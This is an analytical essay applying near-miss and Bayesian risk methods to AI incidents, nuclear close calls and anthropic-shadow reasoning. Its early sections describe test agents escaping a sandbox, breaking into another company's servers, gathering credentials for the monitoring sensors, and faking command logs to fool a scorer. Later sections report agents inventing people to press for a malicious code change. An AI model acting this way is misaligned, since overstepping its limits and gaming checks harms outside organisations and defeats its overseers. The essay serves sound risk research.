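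OpenAI had at least three chances to stop the chain of events. The team that noticed the messages in May had seen the two behaviours that later made the attack possible, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand why those behaviours mattered. On 27 June, staff let the test continue. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken over the package service, and they fixed the flaw they knew about. Tests resumed two days later, and within about a day the agents found another way out.

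OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but used "should have" in a summary from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hindsight probably makes the May signals look clearer than they were. The June alert is harder to excuse because staff had correctly identified that the agents were using an improvised message board and moving through the network, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also notes.

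Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses language models to sort through security alerts. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

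OpenAI has monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate seems plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident closely, and the monitors might do worse against an unfamiliar kind of attack.

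### What the agents reached and what they left alone

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They gained administrator-level access to one group of machines and showed they could make changes in another. They copied four private code repositories and some internal data, and collected credentials for cloud accounts and the company's messaging system. They also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI said the agents broke into four accounts on four outside services in all.

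By 19 July they also had administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

Much of what the agents could have damaged was unharmed. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets, and verified that the software it distributes was clean. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. The agents proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but it never made it into the company's software. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's detailed account, said that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they ran it only as a simulation.

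### Barriers that held by design and barriers that held by luck

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, contrasts the break-in with a case in which nobody could find the model or shut it off. After the break-in, OpenAI could still identify and control the model. The other case can serve as the feared outcome here, worded as "an AI model runs for a month on computers where its developer cannot find it or switch it off".

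A barrier held by design if someone put it there to stop this kind of event and it stopped the chain of events, and by luck if the chain stopped for an unrelated reason. With AI agents, a barrier may also have held because the agents weren't trying to get past it. One way to sort the cases is to ask whether the barrier would hold next time if the agents were trying.

| Barrier or stopping point | Result | Explanation |
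|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and network controls | Failed | Agents found previously unknown flaws |
| Staff response to the June alert | Failed | Staff recognised the activity but let the test continue |
| Monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Absent | OpenAI was not running it on these tests |
| Modal's separation between customers | Held by design | Agents controlled one customer's application but not Modal's platform |
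| Hugging Face's detection and lockout | Held by design, but late | Hugging Face cut off access about two days after the first breach |
| Main coordinating agents | Stopped by luck | Their runs ended abruptly on 12 July, probably for an outside reason |
| Doctored software planted inside OpenAI | Stopped by luck | OpenAI found no evidence that any other job had run it |
| Hugging Face's data and public models | Spared by limited aims | Agents wanted information about the scorer |
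| Controls against copying model weights | Apparently untested | Copying weights would not have helped the agents pass the test |

Hugging Face's lockout is the best example of a barrier that worked as designed, but luck helped there too. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them. By the time Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, activity had fallen sharply. Nobody knows whether the lockout would have worked as well against the full group.

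The agents' limited aims are harder to classify. If OpenAI's training made the agents reluctant to destroy things, their restraint was at least partly a designed barrier. Some agents refused to take part, and one reasoned that the attack was "clearly unethical. We won't." But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase joined in, even though agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One agent stopped because the action looked unauthorised, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". Restraint this easily overcome deserves only a little credit as a barrier.

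The agents' attempts at concealment were also meant to fool the scorer, not people. The agents developed ways to fake the record of the commands they ran, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained such fakes, all apparently small tests. The same techniques could have made the attack harder to investigate if the agents had used them against OpenAI's staff.

The last step is to estimate the chance that the rest of the chain would have followed. The numbers below are invented to show how two reasonable analysts might disagree. Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

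| Remaining step | Less worried analyst | More worried analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Some agents try to keep running outside OpenAI's control | 1% | 10% |
| They gain access to a model's weights | 20% | 50% |
| They copy the weights out before anyone stops them | 30% | 50% |
| The copy runs for a month without being found or shut off | 10% | 40% |
| All four steps | 0.006% | 1% |

The final figures are about 1 in 17,000 and 1 in 100. By the NRC's thresholds, both analysts would call the event a precursor, but only the more worried one would call it significant. Those thresholds are for core damage, and a worse outcome might justify stricter ones. In the table, the analysts disagree most on whether the agents would have tried to escape control at all. Wijk and colleagues did not study whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, because their agreement with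 OpenAI did not cover that question. The agreement also did not cover anything after 13 July, so outsiders have to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of the days when the agents got furthest into its systems.

When Ajeya Cotra remarked that the event felt more than halfway to an AI takeover, she was comparing the agents' behaviour with the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier, not putting the chance of a takeover at over 50%. It is easy to confuse how far events have moved towards an outcome with how likely they are to reach it. They can be halfway there and still have almost no chance of going the rest of the way.

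### Where the method breaks down for AI

An NRC analyst can look up how often diesel generators fail to start, because plants have tested them regularly for decades. Nobody has comparable records for AI sandboxes or for monitors that read a model's reasoning, so each of the invented percentages above could be wrong by a factor of ten. Developers could collect some data by attacking their own barriers and then publish the failure rates, although staged attacks may not resemble real ones.

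Multiplying probabilities also understates the risk when barriers can fail together. Suppose two barriers each fail once in 100 times. If they are independent, both fail once in 10,000 times. If one in ten failures of the first also disables the second, both fail about once in 900. The NRC's models allow for shared causes like this, but someone analysing an AI incident has to find them first. At OpenAI, the package service was supposed to keep the agents off the internet, but it gave them a way out, a place to exchange messages and a store of credentials. The agents could also read credentials for the security sensors meant to detect them. OpenAI concluded that its controls need to be independent and that it should not assume any single one is fully secure.

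Unlike corrosion in a steel lid, an AI agent can look for the weakest part of the sandbox that contains it, so a low chance of the barrier failing on any one attempt is much less reassuring. The agents took about 17,600 recorded actions during the attack, most of which failed. If each action had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be about 83%. Real attempts are not independent. Agents that share what they learn could do better than this, while a barrier with no flaws would stop every attempt. In either case, thousands of failed attempts are weak evidence that a barrier is sound if the agents can keep trying.

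AI capabilities also change from one event to the next. The Davis-Besse reactor changed little from year to year, so an estimate of its risk stayed useful for some time. OpenAI's prototype had been trained partly while agents had unintended access to a message board and the internet, and its tendency to probe its surroundings rose during at least one training run. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The same barrier may hold against one model and fail against its successor. An estimate of how close an AI event came to disaster should therefore specify the model and the date, and analysts should redo it when a more capable model goes into the same environment.

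## How far a near-miss or a disaster should move a risk estimate

The conditional probability of disaster describes a single event. A policymaker usually wants to know something else, such as how likely the feared outcome is in the coming year, and that also depends on how often dangerous chains begin. If people slip on the oily staircase ten times a year, and one slip in 250 is fatal, the workshop can expect 10 × 1/250 = 0.04 deaths a year, or one every 25 years. In general:

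Expected disasters per year = precursors per year × conditional probability of disaster

When the result is small, it is almost the same as the chance of at least one disaster in the year.

Analysts split the risk this way because data on precursors arrive much sooner than data on disasters. A workshop might go decades without a death, but people slip there almost every month. The National Academy of Engineering considers this abundance of data one of the main attractions of studying precursors. In the academy's volume on precursors, the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell recalls using the first 33 flights of the space shuttle to estimate the chance of an accident caused by its heat-shield tiles, although no shuttle had yet been lost that way.

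Near-misses become less useful as disasters accumulate. If an analyst has seen n precursors in T years, and d of them were disasters, the estimated rate of disasters is n/T × d/n, which is just d/T, however many near-misses there were. Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, therefore recommend precursor data for cases where accidents are sparse, and used simulations to compare several ways of turning it into an estimate. AI catastrophes are extremely rare, so the recommendation fits them.

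A near-miss affects both parts of the formula. It suggests that chains of events leading towards disaster begin more often than the analyst thought, but because this one ended harmlessly, it also suggests that they are less likely to end in disaster. "The system failed" and "the system worked" can both be correct descriptions of a near-miss, and the analyst can use the calculation to weigh them.

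### Adding real events to an imaginary record

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence. It requires a starting belief, called a prior, which is easiest to picture as an imaginary record of past events.

In the Hugging Face case, the feared outcome is an AI model running loose for a month, and the precursor is an AI agent breaking into another organisation's systems. To use invented numbers, an analyst's belief about the rate of break-ins might be about as firm as if they had watched for one year and seen one. Their belief about the conditional probability that a break-in ends in disaster might be about as firm as if they had watched 100 break-ins and seen one do so. The starting estimate of the risk would then be 1 × 1/100, or 1% a year.

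A year passes with five break-ins, none of which causes a disaster. The analyst adds this real record to the imaginary one, which gives six break-ins in two years, or three a year, and one disaster in 105 break-ins. The new estimate is 3 × 1/105, or about 2.9% a year, almost three times the old one.

| What happens in the year | Break-ins per year | Conditional probability | Expected disasters per year |
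|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1 | 1/100 | 1% |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1/100 | 0.5% |
| One near-miss | 1 | 1/101 | 0.99% |
| One disaster | 1 | 2/101 | 2.0% |
| Five near-misses | 3 | 1/105 | 2.9% |
| Four near-misses and a disaster | 3 | 2/105 | 5.7% |

With these priors, a year with five near-misses should raise the analyst's risk estimate more than a year with one disaster and no near-misses, because the analyst already thought that break-ins occasionally end in disaster but didn't expect them to be so common.

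The quiet year halves the estimate because the analyst knew so little about the rate to begin with. The calculation assumes that somebody would have noticed a break-in. If nobody was checking the logs, the analyst learns almost nothing from the year, and the estimate should stay close to 1%.

### The formulas

Statisticians describe the imaginary record for the rate with a gamma distribution and the one for the conditional probability with a beta distribution. The example used Gamma(1, 1) and Beta(1, 99).

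| | Rate of precursors (λ) | Conditional probability (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Gamma(α, β), with mean α/β | Beta(a, b), with mean a/(a + b) |
| New data | n precursors in T years | d disasters among n precursors |
| Updated belief | Gamma(α + n, β + T) | Beta(a + d, b + n − d) |
| Updated mean | (α + n)/(β + T) | (a + d)/(a + b + n) |

The updates are simple additions because the priors have the same form, as functions of the rate λ, as the probability of the data. If precursors arrive at random at a steady rate λ, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing n of them in T years is proportional to λ^n × e^(−λT). The gamma prior gives each possible rate a weight proportional to λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ). Multiplying the two, as Bayes' theorem requires, gives λ^(α+n−1) × e^(−(β+T)λ), which is another gamma distribution with n added to α and T added to β.

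We update the conditional probability the same way. If every precursor has the same chance p of ending in disaster, the number of disasters follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of d disasters among n precursors is proportional to p^d × (1−p)^(n−d). The beta prior is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). Multiplying the two expressions adds d to a and n−d, the number of harmless endings, to b.

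The expected number of disasters per year is the product of the two updated means:

(α + n)/(β + T) × (a + d)/(a + b + n)

This last multiplication is valid only if the analyst's beliefs about λ and p are independent, meaning that learning about one would not change the analyst's beliefs about the other.

### When near-misses are good news

The five near-misses raised the estimate because the analyst had expected about one. They would have lowered it slightly if long experience had already established a rate of five break-ins a year. The starting estimate would then have been 5 × 1/100, or 5%. Another year with five harmless break-ins would leave the rate unchanged but lower the conditional probability to 1/105, so the estimate would fall to about 4.8%.

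With the original priors, one near-miss matches the expected number, so the risk estimate barely moves, from 1% to 0.99%. Two near-misses would raise it to about 1.5%.

Vicki Bier and Ali Mosleh's *The analysis of accident precursors and near misses* (1990) and a paper by Stan Kaplan from the same year, which uses the space shuttle as its example, both consider how a near-miss should change a risk estimate. The answer is easier to see if the risk is split into how often a chain of events leading towards an accident begins and how likely the barriers are to stop it. A near-miss should raise the estimate when it shows that precursors are more common than people thought, or reveals a chain that nobody had considered. It should lower the estimate when people already knew how often the chain begins but not whether the barriers would hold. An AI company that says its defences worked is relying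 on the second case, so it should be able to show that it had expected about that many attacks. OpenAI could not easily have said this in July 2026, because it had expected its agents to stay off the internet.

Kaplan and Garrick (1979) had applied the same kind of reasoning to a harmless record eleven years earlier, in *On the Use of a Bayesian Reasoning in Safety and Reliability Decisions*. From the history of trains carrying spent nuclear fuel, they showed that the rate of radioactive releases was highly unlikely to be as high as one in 1,000 shipments. A large number of shipments can support this conclusion because, if one in 1,000 did release radioactivity, the chance of 3,000 in a row without a release would be only about 5%.

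Five harmless break-ins support a much weaker conclusion, because even if one in ten break-ins ended in disaster, five in a row would end harmlessly 59% of the time. An analyst would need about 3,000 harmless break-ins to show with similar confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 ends in disaster, and that many break-ins would itself be alarming.

### What the disaster itself adds

In the table, a year with four near-misses and a disaster gives exactly twice the risk estimate of a year with five near-misses. Both years have five precursors, so the precursor rate is the same. The updated conditional probability of disaster is a/(a + b + n) if all n precursors end harmlessly and (a + 1)/(a + b + n) if one is a disaster. The ratio of the second to the first is (a + 1)/a, which is 2 when a = 1.

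Everything else cancels out, including b and the number of precursors. How much the bad ending adds depends only on a, which is the number of disasters in the analyst's imaginary record. Three analysts might all start with a conditional probability of 1% but react very differently to the next precursor:

| Prior | After a harmless ending | After a disaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(10, 990) | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.1 |
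| Beta(1, 99) | 0.99% | 2.0% | 2 |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 0.9% | 10% | 11 |

The analyst in the top row is like a road-safety statistician who has seen many fatal crashes and learns little about the danger of driving from one more. The analyst in the bottom row has a theoretical argument that disaster is possible but hardly any experience to support it. A disaster therefore moves people's estimates most when they had the least reason to believe in the mechanism, and a second disaster moves them less than the first. For the analyst in the bottom row, the second disaster multiplies the estimate by a further 2.1/1.1, or about 1.9.

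These analysts could also disagree about which year was worse. For the analyst with Beta(1, 99), five near-misses raise the risk estimate more than a lone disaster does. For the analyst with Beta(0.1, 9.9), five near-misses raise the yearly estimate from 1% to 2%, while a lone disaster raises it to 10%. Someone who gives near-misses little weight but says a disaster would change their mind may therefore be consistent. But they should admit that their low estimate rests on very little evidence, because otherwise a disaster would not change it so much.

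The factor (a + 1)/a applies only to the outcome that occurred. If an AI-assisted attack on hospitals kills a thousand people, the estimate for mass death should rise by the full factor. For human extinction, the same attack is at most a near-miss. It may show that a chain of events that could lead to extinction begins more often than people thought, but it doesn't test the later steps.

### "This cannot happen"

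A beta prior always allows some chance of disaster, but many people believe the chain cannot reach the feared outcome because some barrier will always stop it.

Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure that precursors cannot end in disaster, and thinks that if they are wrong, one precursor in ten does. Their estimate of the probability that a precursor ends in disaster is 10% × 10%, or 1%, the same as the three analysts' estimate. After five harmless endings, the chance that they are wrong falls from 10% to about 6%, and their estimate falls to about 0.6%. Fifty harmless endings would bring it close to zero. A single disaster would prove them wrong and raise their estimate to 10%.

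Even an alarming near-miss is compatible with the belief that the last barrier always holds, because that barrier either held or was never tested. Only a disaster refutes that belief. Someone who gives the disaster a probability of exactly zero cannot use Bayes' theorem to revise that estimate, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. After a disaster, they would have to replace their model.

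A near-miss can still refute narrower claims about the earlier steps. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes a similar point about tests, that completing a task establishes a lower bound on what a system can do. OpenAI's agents showed in July that they could break into another company's production systems, so nobody can now argue that this step is impossible. Sceptics who want to keep a near-zero estimate have to base it on the remaining steps. But a demonstrated capability doesn't establish how often a system will use it elsewhere. To estimate that, an analyst needs to count the occasions on which nothing went wrong.

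### Ten runs out of 122

Five break-ins in 50 tests suggest a much higher risk than five in 50 million. News reports of AI incidents rarely include the denominator, the number of times the event could have happened. An organisation that runs the same test many times can supply it.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking challenge in which agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. The agents had access to the real internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' anti-hacking filters to measure what the models could do. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. One agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused it.

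AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the number of runs as well as the number of failures. The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. AISI found no resulting harm. The breakdown below is based on its figures.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
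| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

An analyst who starts with Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and then sees the event in 10 of 122 runs would estimate an average rate of 11/124, or about 9%. If the runs were independent, there would be a 95% chance that the true rate lies between roughly 5% and 14%. Without the total number of runs, the analyst would know only that the event had happened ten times.

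The overall rate depends on the mix of models, so it is less useful than it looks. AISI might have seen about 25 bad runs if it had used Mythos 5 for every run, but it would have seen one in 79 if it had left that model out. The 44 clean runs with other models are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because a model that misbehaves in one run in 20 would have about a 10% chance of producing 44 clean runs.

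The rate also applies only to this kind of test. Some runs had a faulty prompt that led the agent to think the task was impossible without going out of bounds, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI does not claim to know how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, but describes it as "possible, sustained, and new".

The beta update counts all ten runs as harmless endings, which would lower the mean of a Beta(1, 99) prior from 1% to about 0.91%. That is too generous, because AISI judged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on an alert human. Where investigators have used the barriers to estimate how close an event came to causing harm, their estimate should replace the simple count.

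### Choosing the denominator

Anthropic, the company that makes Mythos 5, had its own incidents in hacking tests built by an outside partner. Its models were told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open, and some of them attacked real companies. Anthropic (2026) first found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. It then found a fourth in transcripts that its search had missed. When it later searched about 481 million transcripts, it found only the same four, or one in 120 million.

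The rate fell by a factor of more than 2,000 while the number of known incidents rose. The wider search covered training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking, so most of those transcripts offered little opportunity for an attack. One in 120 million might be the right figure for how common such attacks are across all of Anthropic's records, but it would badly mislead someone deciding whether to run another hacking test with the internet connected. The denominator should count occasions similar to the one the decision is about.

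The number of incidents also depends on what counts as a single incident. One of Anthropic's four incidents consisted of four separate runs against the same target, so the total could just as well be seven.

Unlike reactor engineers, AI developers can replay an event from a saved transcript. In one of the incidents, an internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real. When Anthropic re-ran the model from earlier points, it continued the attack most of the time, which suggests that the harmless ending was partly luck and not only the model's good judgement acting as a barrier. A beta prior of (1, 99) would hardly move after one such ending, but with a hundred replays developers could measure directly how often this barrier fails. However, a model may behave differently in a replay, where the environment really is a simulation.

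### Systems that change

The formulas assume that next year's precursors will resemble last year's, but AI models change too quickly for that assumption to hold. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. By contrast, AISI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

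An analyst can allow for this by discounting old data. If last year's systems were only partly like this year's, each old break-in might count as half an event and the year as half a year. The five near-misses then give an estimate of about 2.3% instead of 2.9%. The discount pulls the estimate back towards the prior, which is reasonable if the prior was reasonable, but the choice of one half is a guess. The analyst should discount a good record in the same way as a bad one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, acknowledges a related point, that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

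### Events that are linked

The formulas also treat each precursor as an independent event. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Suppose that six of the nine bad Mythos 5 runs misbehaved only because they found these messages. The rate at which an agent starts such behaviour on its own would then be three in 37 (about 8%) instead of nine in 43 (about 21%). The chance that one agent's misbehaviour spreads to others would be a separate danger, which the simple rate does not show. The attack on Hugging Face also involved about 700 agents, but counting it as 700 near-misses would be absurd.

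Precursor data can help to uncover links between failures. The National Academy of Engineering points out that if two failures occur together more often than expected from their separate rates, they probably share a cause. *A Bayesian method for analyzing dependencies in precursor data* describes one of the formal tools for finding these links.

Harmless near-misses can raise a risk estimate, because careless organisations may have both more precursors and weaker barriers. Suppose a company is equally likely to be careful, with an average of one break-in a year and a 1% chance that each ends in disaster, or careless, with an average of five a year and a 4% chance. The initial estimate of the chance that a break-in ends in disaster is the average, 2.5%. After a year with five harmless break-ins, the analyst should be about 98% sure that the company is careless, because a careful one would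 hardly ever have so many. The estimated chance that a break-in ends in disaster rises to about 3.9%, and the expected number of disasters per year almost doubles, from 0.105 to 0.196.

This seems to describe most organisations better than the independent version does, so near-misses will usually be worse news than the simple formula suggests. They can be good news, but only when the rate is well known and the quality of the barriers has little to do with whatever caused the precursors.

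### Priors that someone made up

The Beta(1, 99) prior was invented, and other priors give very different results. After five near-misses, Beta(1, 9) gives an estimate of 20% a year, and Beta(1, 999) gives 0.3%.

This choice has less effect on the size of the change. Those two estimates began at 10% and 0.1%, so the near-misses doubled one and tripled the other. The analyst's confidence in the expected rate of break-ins matters more. If the rate of one a year came from ten years of records, five near-misses would raise the risk estimate only from 1% to 1.3%. If the rate was little more than a guess, worth about five weeks of records, they would raise the risk estimate to 4.4%. Five near-misses therefore support the claim that a risk is probably higher than an analyst thought, perhaps two or three times as high, much better than they support any particular figure for it. Whether the higher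 estimate justifies action depends on what the protective measures cost.

Priors drawn from engineering models tend to be too low because the models typically include only known causes of accidents. *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018) warns that these can be a small fraction of the total in a new system, and gives the space shuttle as an example. Before July 2026, a list of ways for an AI agent to escape a test might well have left out an internal service for downloading software. A surprising near-miss should therefore move an analyst's estimate for two reasons. It adds an event to the record, and it gives the analyst reason to doubt the list of causes behind the prior.

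Analysts who disagree can limit the damage by writing down their priors before the next event and publishing the estimates that several different priors produce. If every plausible prior gives an estimate that would justify the same decision, it matters little that the priors are invented. If the decision changes with the prior, the data have not settled the question, and saying so is more honest than publishing a single figure such as 2.9%. Even with careful priors, the estimate depends on the assumption that any disaster would enter the record, which is false for a disaster that leaves nobody to record it.

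## Catastrophes that would leave nobody to learn from them

After the crash of TWA Flight 514 killed everyone on board in 1974, investigators could work out what the crew had misunderstood, and regulators could set up a reporting system. Human extinction would leave no investigators. If people permanently lost control of AI systems, survivors might understand what had gone wrong, but by definition they could no longer put it right. Decisions about either outcome can therefore draw only on near-misses, smaller harms and theory. A sceptic who won't act against extinction without proof that the last barrier can fail will not get that proof in time.

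Nuclear war is the best existing comparison. A large one might not kill everybody, but *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report from the think tank Chatham House, cites research suggesting that smoke from even a limited war could put up to two billion people at risk of starvation. No two nuclear powers have fought a war in which both used nuclear weapons, but there are decades of near-misses to study.

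### Petrov's false alarm

On the night of 25 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was covering another officer's shift at the control centre for the Soviet Union's missile-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, the system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Protocol required him to tell his superiors immediately, because Soviet leaders would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate.

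Petrov thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and the system could not make out any missile trails. He reported a false alarm, then waited another 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. The satellite had apparently mistaken reflected sunlight for launches.

Historians still disagree about basic details, such as whether Petrov reported the alarm. Lewis and colleagues point out that someone further up the chain of command might also have concluded that the alarm was false. If so, the world was safer that night than the usual account suggests, though nobody knows by how much.

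### Two attempts to compile the record

Lewis and colleagues used declassified documents, testimony and interviews to assemble 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which misjudgement or escalation nearly led to the use of nuclear weapons. They left out accidents with the weapons themselves, as well as the Berlin crisis of 1961, which they thought was driven by deliberate strategy rather than misperception. They concluded that the probability of inadvertent use was higher than widely believed, but did not put a number on it.

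The report's list of nuclear close calls has the same weakness as a list of AI incidents. The United States and Britain have released more information than other nuclear powers, so they look more accident-prone, and the list has no cases from China or North Korea. The political scientist Andrew Bennett suggests that a fuller list could still help set a lower bound on the risk, since there are presumably more close calls than the public knows about.

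Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, collected 60 incidents and sorted them into 14 scenarios. The scenarios have two main branches. In one, a state knows that it is not under nuclear attack but strikes first anyway. In the other, it wrongly believes that an attack has begun and "retaliates". The expected number of nuclear wars per year is then:

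(threats per year × chance that a threat leads to a deliberate first strike) + (false beliefs of attack per year × chance that a false belief leads to "retaliation")

Each half is a rate of precursors multiplied by a conditional probability of disaster. The historical record helps in estimating the rates but is much less useful for the conditional probabilities. In an earlier model that Baum and colleagues describe, Martin Hellman used history to estimate that events which could start a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 happen 0.06 times a year, and that a third of them become such a crisis. There was no record of how often a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, or how often that leads to full-scale war, so Hellman tried values from 10% to 50% for each. Multiplying the four numbers gives an annual probability of full-scale war between about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200, depending on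 the values chosen for the last two.

Baum and colleagues declined to estimate a total probability because it would have required too much guesswork about how close each incident came to war, which experts dispute. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine that was carrying a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. The submarine's communications officer later said that Arkhipov had helped calm the captain down, but that the crew never came close to firing deliberately.

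### Did the safeguards work?

The political scientist Scott Sagan reads the record as evidence that the safety system was fragile. In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, he describes an incident on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when a bear set off an intruder alarm at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota. The wrong klaxon then sounded at an airfield in Wisconsin, and nuclear-armed aircraft headed for the runway before anyone corrected the mistake. A precaution against sabotage had nearly sent nuclear weapons into the air. Sagan argues that there are "inherent limits to nuclear weapons safety", however careful an organisation is.

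Benoît Pelopidas, a co-author of *Too Close for Comfort*, puts more weight on luck. He and his co-authors argue that the usual explanation for the absence of nuclear war, deterrence through fear of retaliation, leaves out both luck and the people who broke the rules at the right moment. Petrov, for example, had a scientific background that helped him interpret the data, and he was on duty only because he was covering for somebody else.

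Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that the people in charge of nuclear weapons were nearly always careful and that the world did not owe its survival to luck. The historian Francis Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, similarly suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

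Some incidents fit this view well. Early on 3 June 1980, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser, received a call saying that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way, then another saying 2,200. About a minute before he was due to tell President Carter, he learned from a third call that no other warning system had detected any missiles. A computer chip had failed, and independent sensors had caught the error, as their designers intended.

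The 1980 alarm is therefore better evidence for the safeguards than the 1983 one, because in 1983 the barrier was one man's willingness to depart from protocol. But even if every barrier had held by design, the record would be too short to show that the barriers are reliable. If each of Tertrais's 12 technical incidents had carried a 10% chance of starting a war, there would still have been a 28% chance that all 12 ended harmlessly.

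### The anthropic shadow

The absence of past catastrophes may be weak evidence that the risk is low. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that survivors see fewer catastrophes than the actual risk would suggest, because the worst ones leave nobody to see them.

Suppose that, over some long period, a planet like Earth has a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption, and that intelligent life has a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 have no eruption. The other 500 do, and life survives on 50 of them. That leaves 550 planets with survivors, of which only 50, or about 9%, have an eruption in their past. If P is the probability of the catastrophe and Q is the chance of surviving it, then:

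Probability that survivors find a catastrophe in their past = PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

Survivors would estimate the probability at 9%, which is the number of planets that had the catastrophe and survived divided by the number of all planets with survivors. The true probability, 50%, is 5.5 times as high. As the chance of surviving the catastrophe approaches zero, so does the share of survivors with one in their past, however likely the catastrophe is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates from history when the event would certainly have killed everyone.

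Ćirković and colleagues criticise physicists' argument that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years, at higher energies than colliders can reach, without destroying them. They reply that nobody could have observed anything else. A better estimate would use evidence that does not depend on our survival. For instance, astronomers can count asteroids with telescopes instead of relying only on craters on Earth.

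Ćirković and colleagues deal mainly with natural hazards and say that deep history usually reveals little about man-made ones. Baum and colleagues still apply the idea to nuclear war, as one reason to think the risk is higher than its historical frequency suggests.

### Why no correction may be due

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The formula starts from a known rate of eruptions and gives the number that survivors should expect to find. Analysts instead know how many eruptions there were and want to find the rate. They also know that life survived, which is evidence that eruptions are rare.

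Suppose survivors look back over 11 equal periods and find one eruption. They are choosing between the theory that the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 and the theory that it is 1 in 11. As before, life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption.

| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | Which theory it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by about 280 to 1 |
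| There was exactly one eruption, given that life survived | 39% | 9.9% | 1 in 2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by about 72 to 1 |

The shadow argument relies on the middle row. Survivors who find one eruption in 11 periods have some reason to suspect a higher rate, but their survival is much stronger evidence for a lower one. The combined odds of 72 to 1 are the same as they would be if eruptions never killed anyone, because the 10% chance of surviving the one eruption appears under both theories and cancels out. The survivors can therefore treat the observed frequency as they would the frequency of heads in a series of coin tosses.

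People can learn from the record of past eruptions even though nobody would be here to read a much worse one. Whether anyone exists to read the record depends heavily on how often fatal eruptions happen. A fishing net with six-inch holes is different, because the size of the holes normally has nothing to do with which fish are in the pond, and catching only large fish with it teaches nothing about small ones. Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched Earth throughout. She could have seen life there end, so she can learn from the fact that it did not. A human who knows the same facts about Earth has no reason to reach a different estimate.

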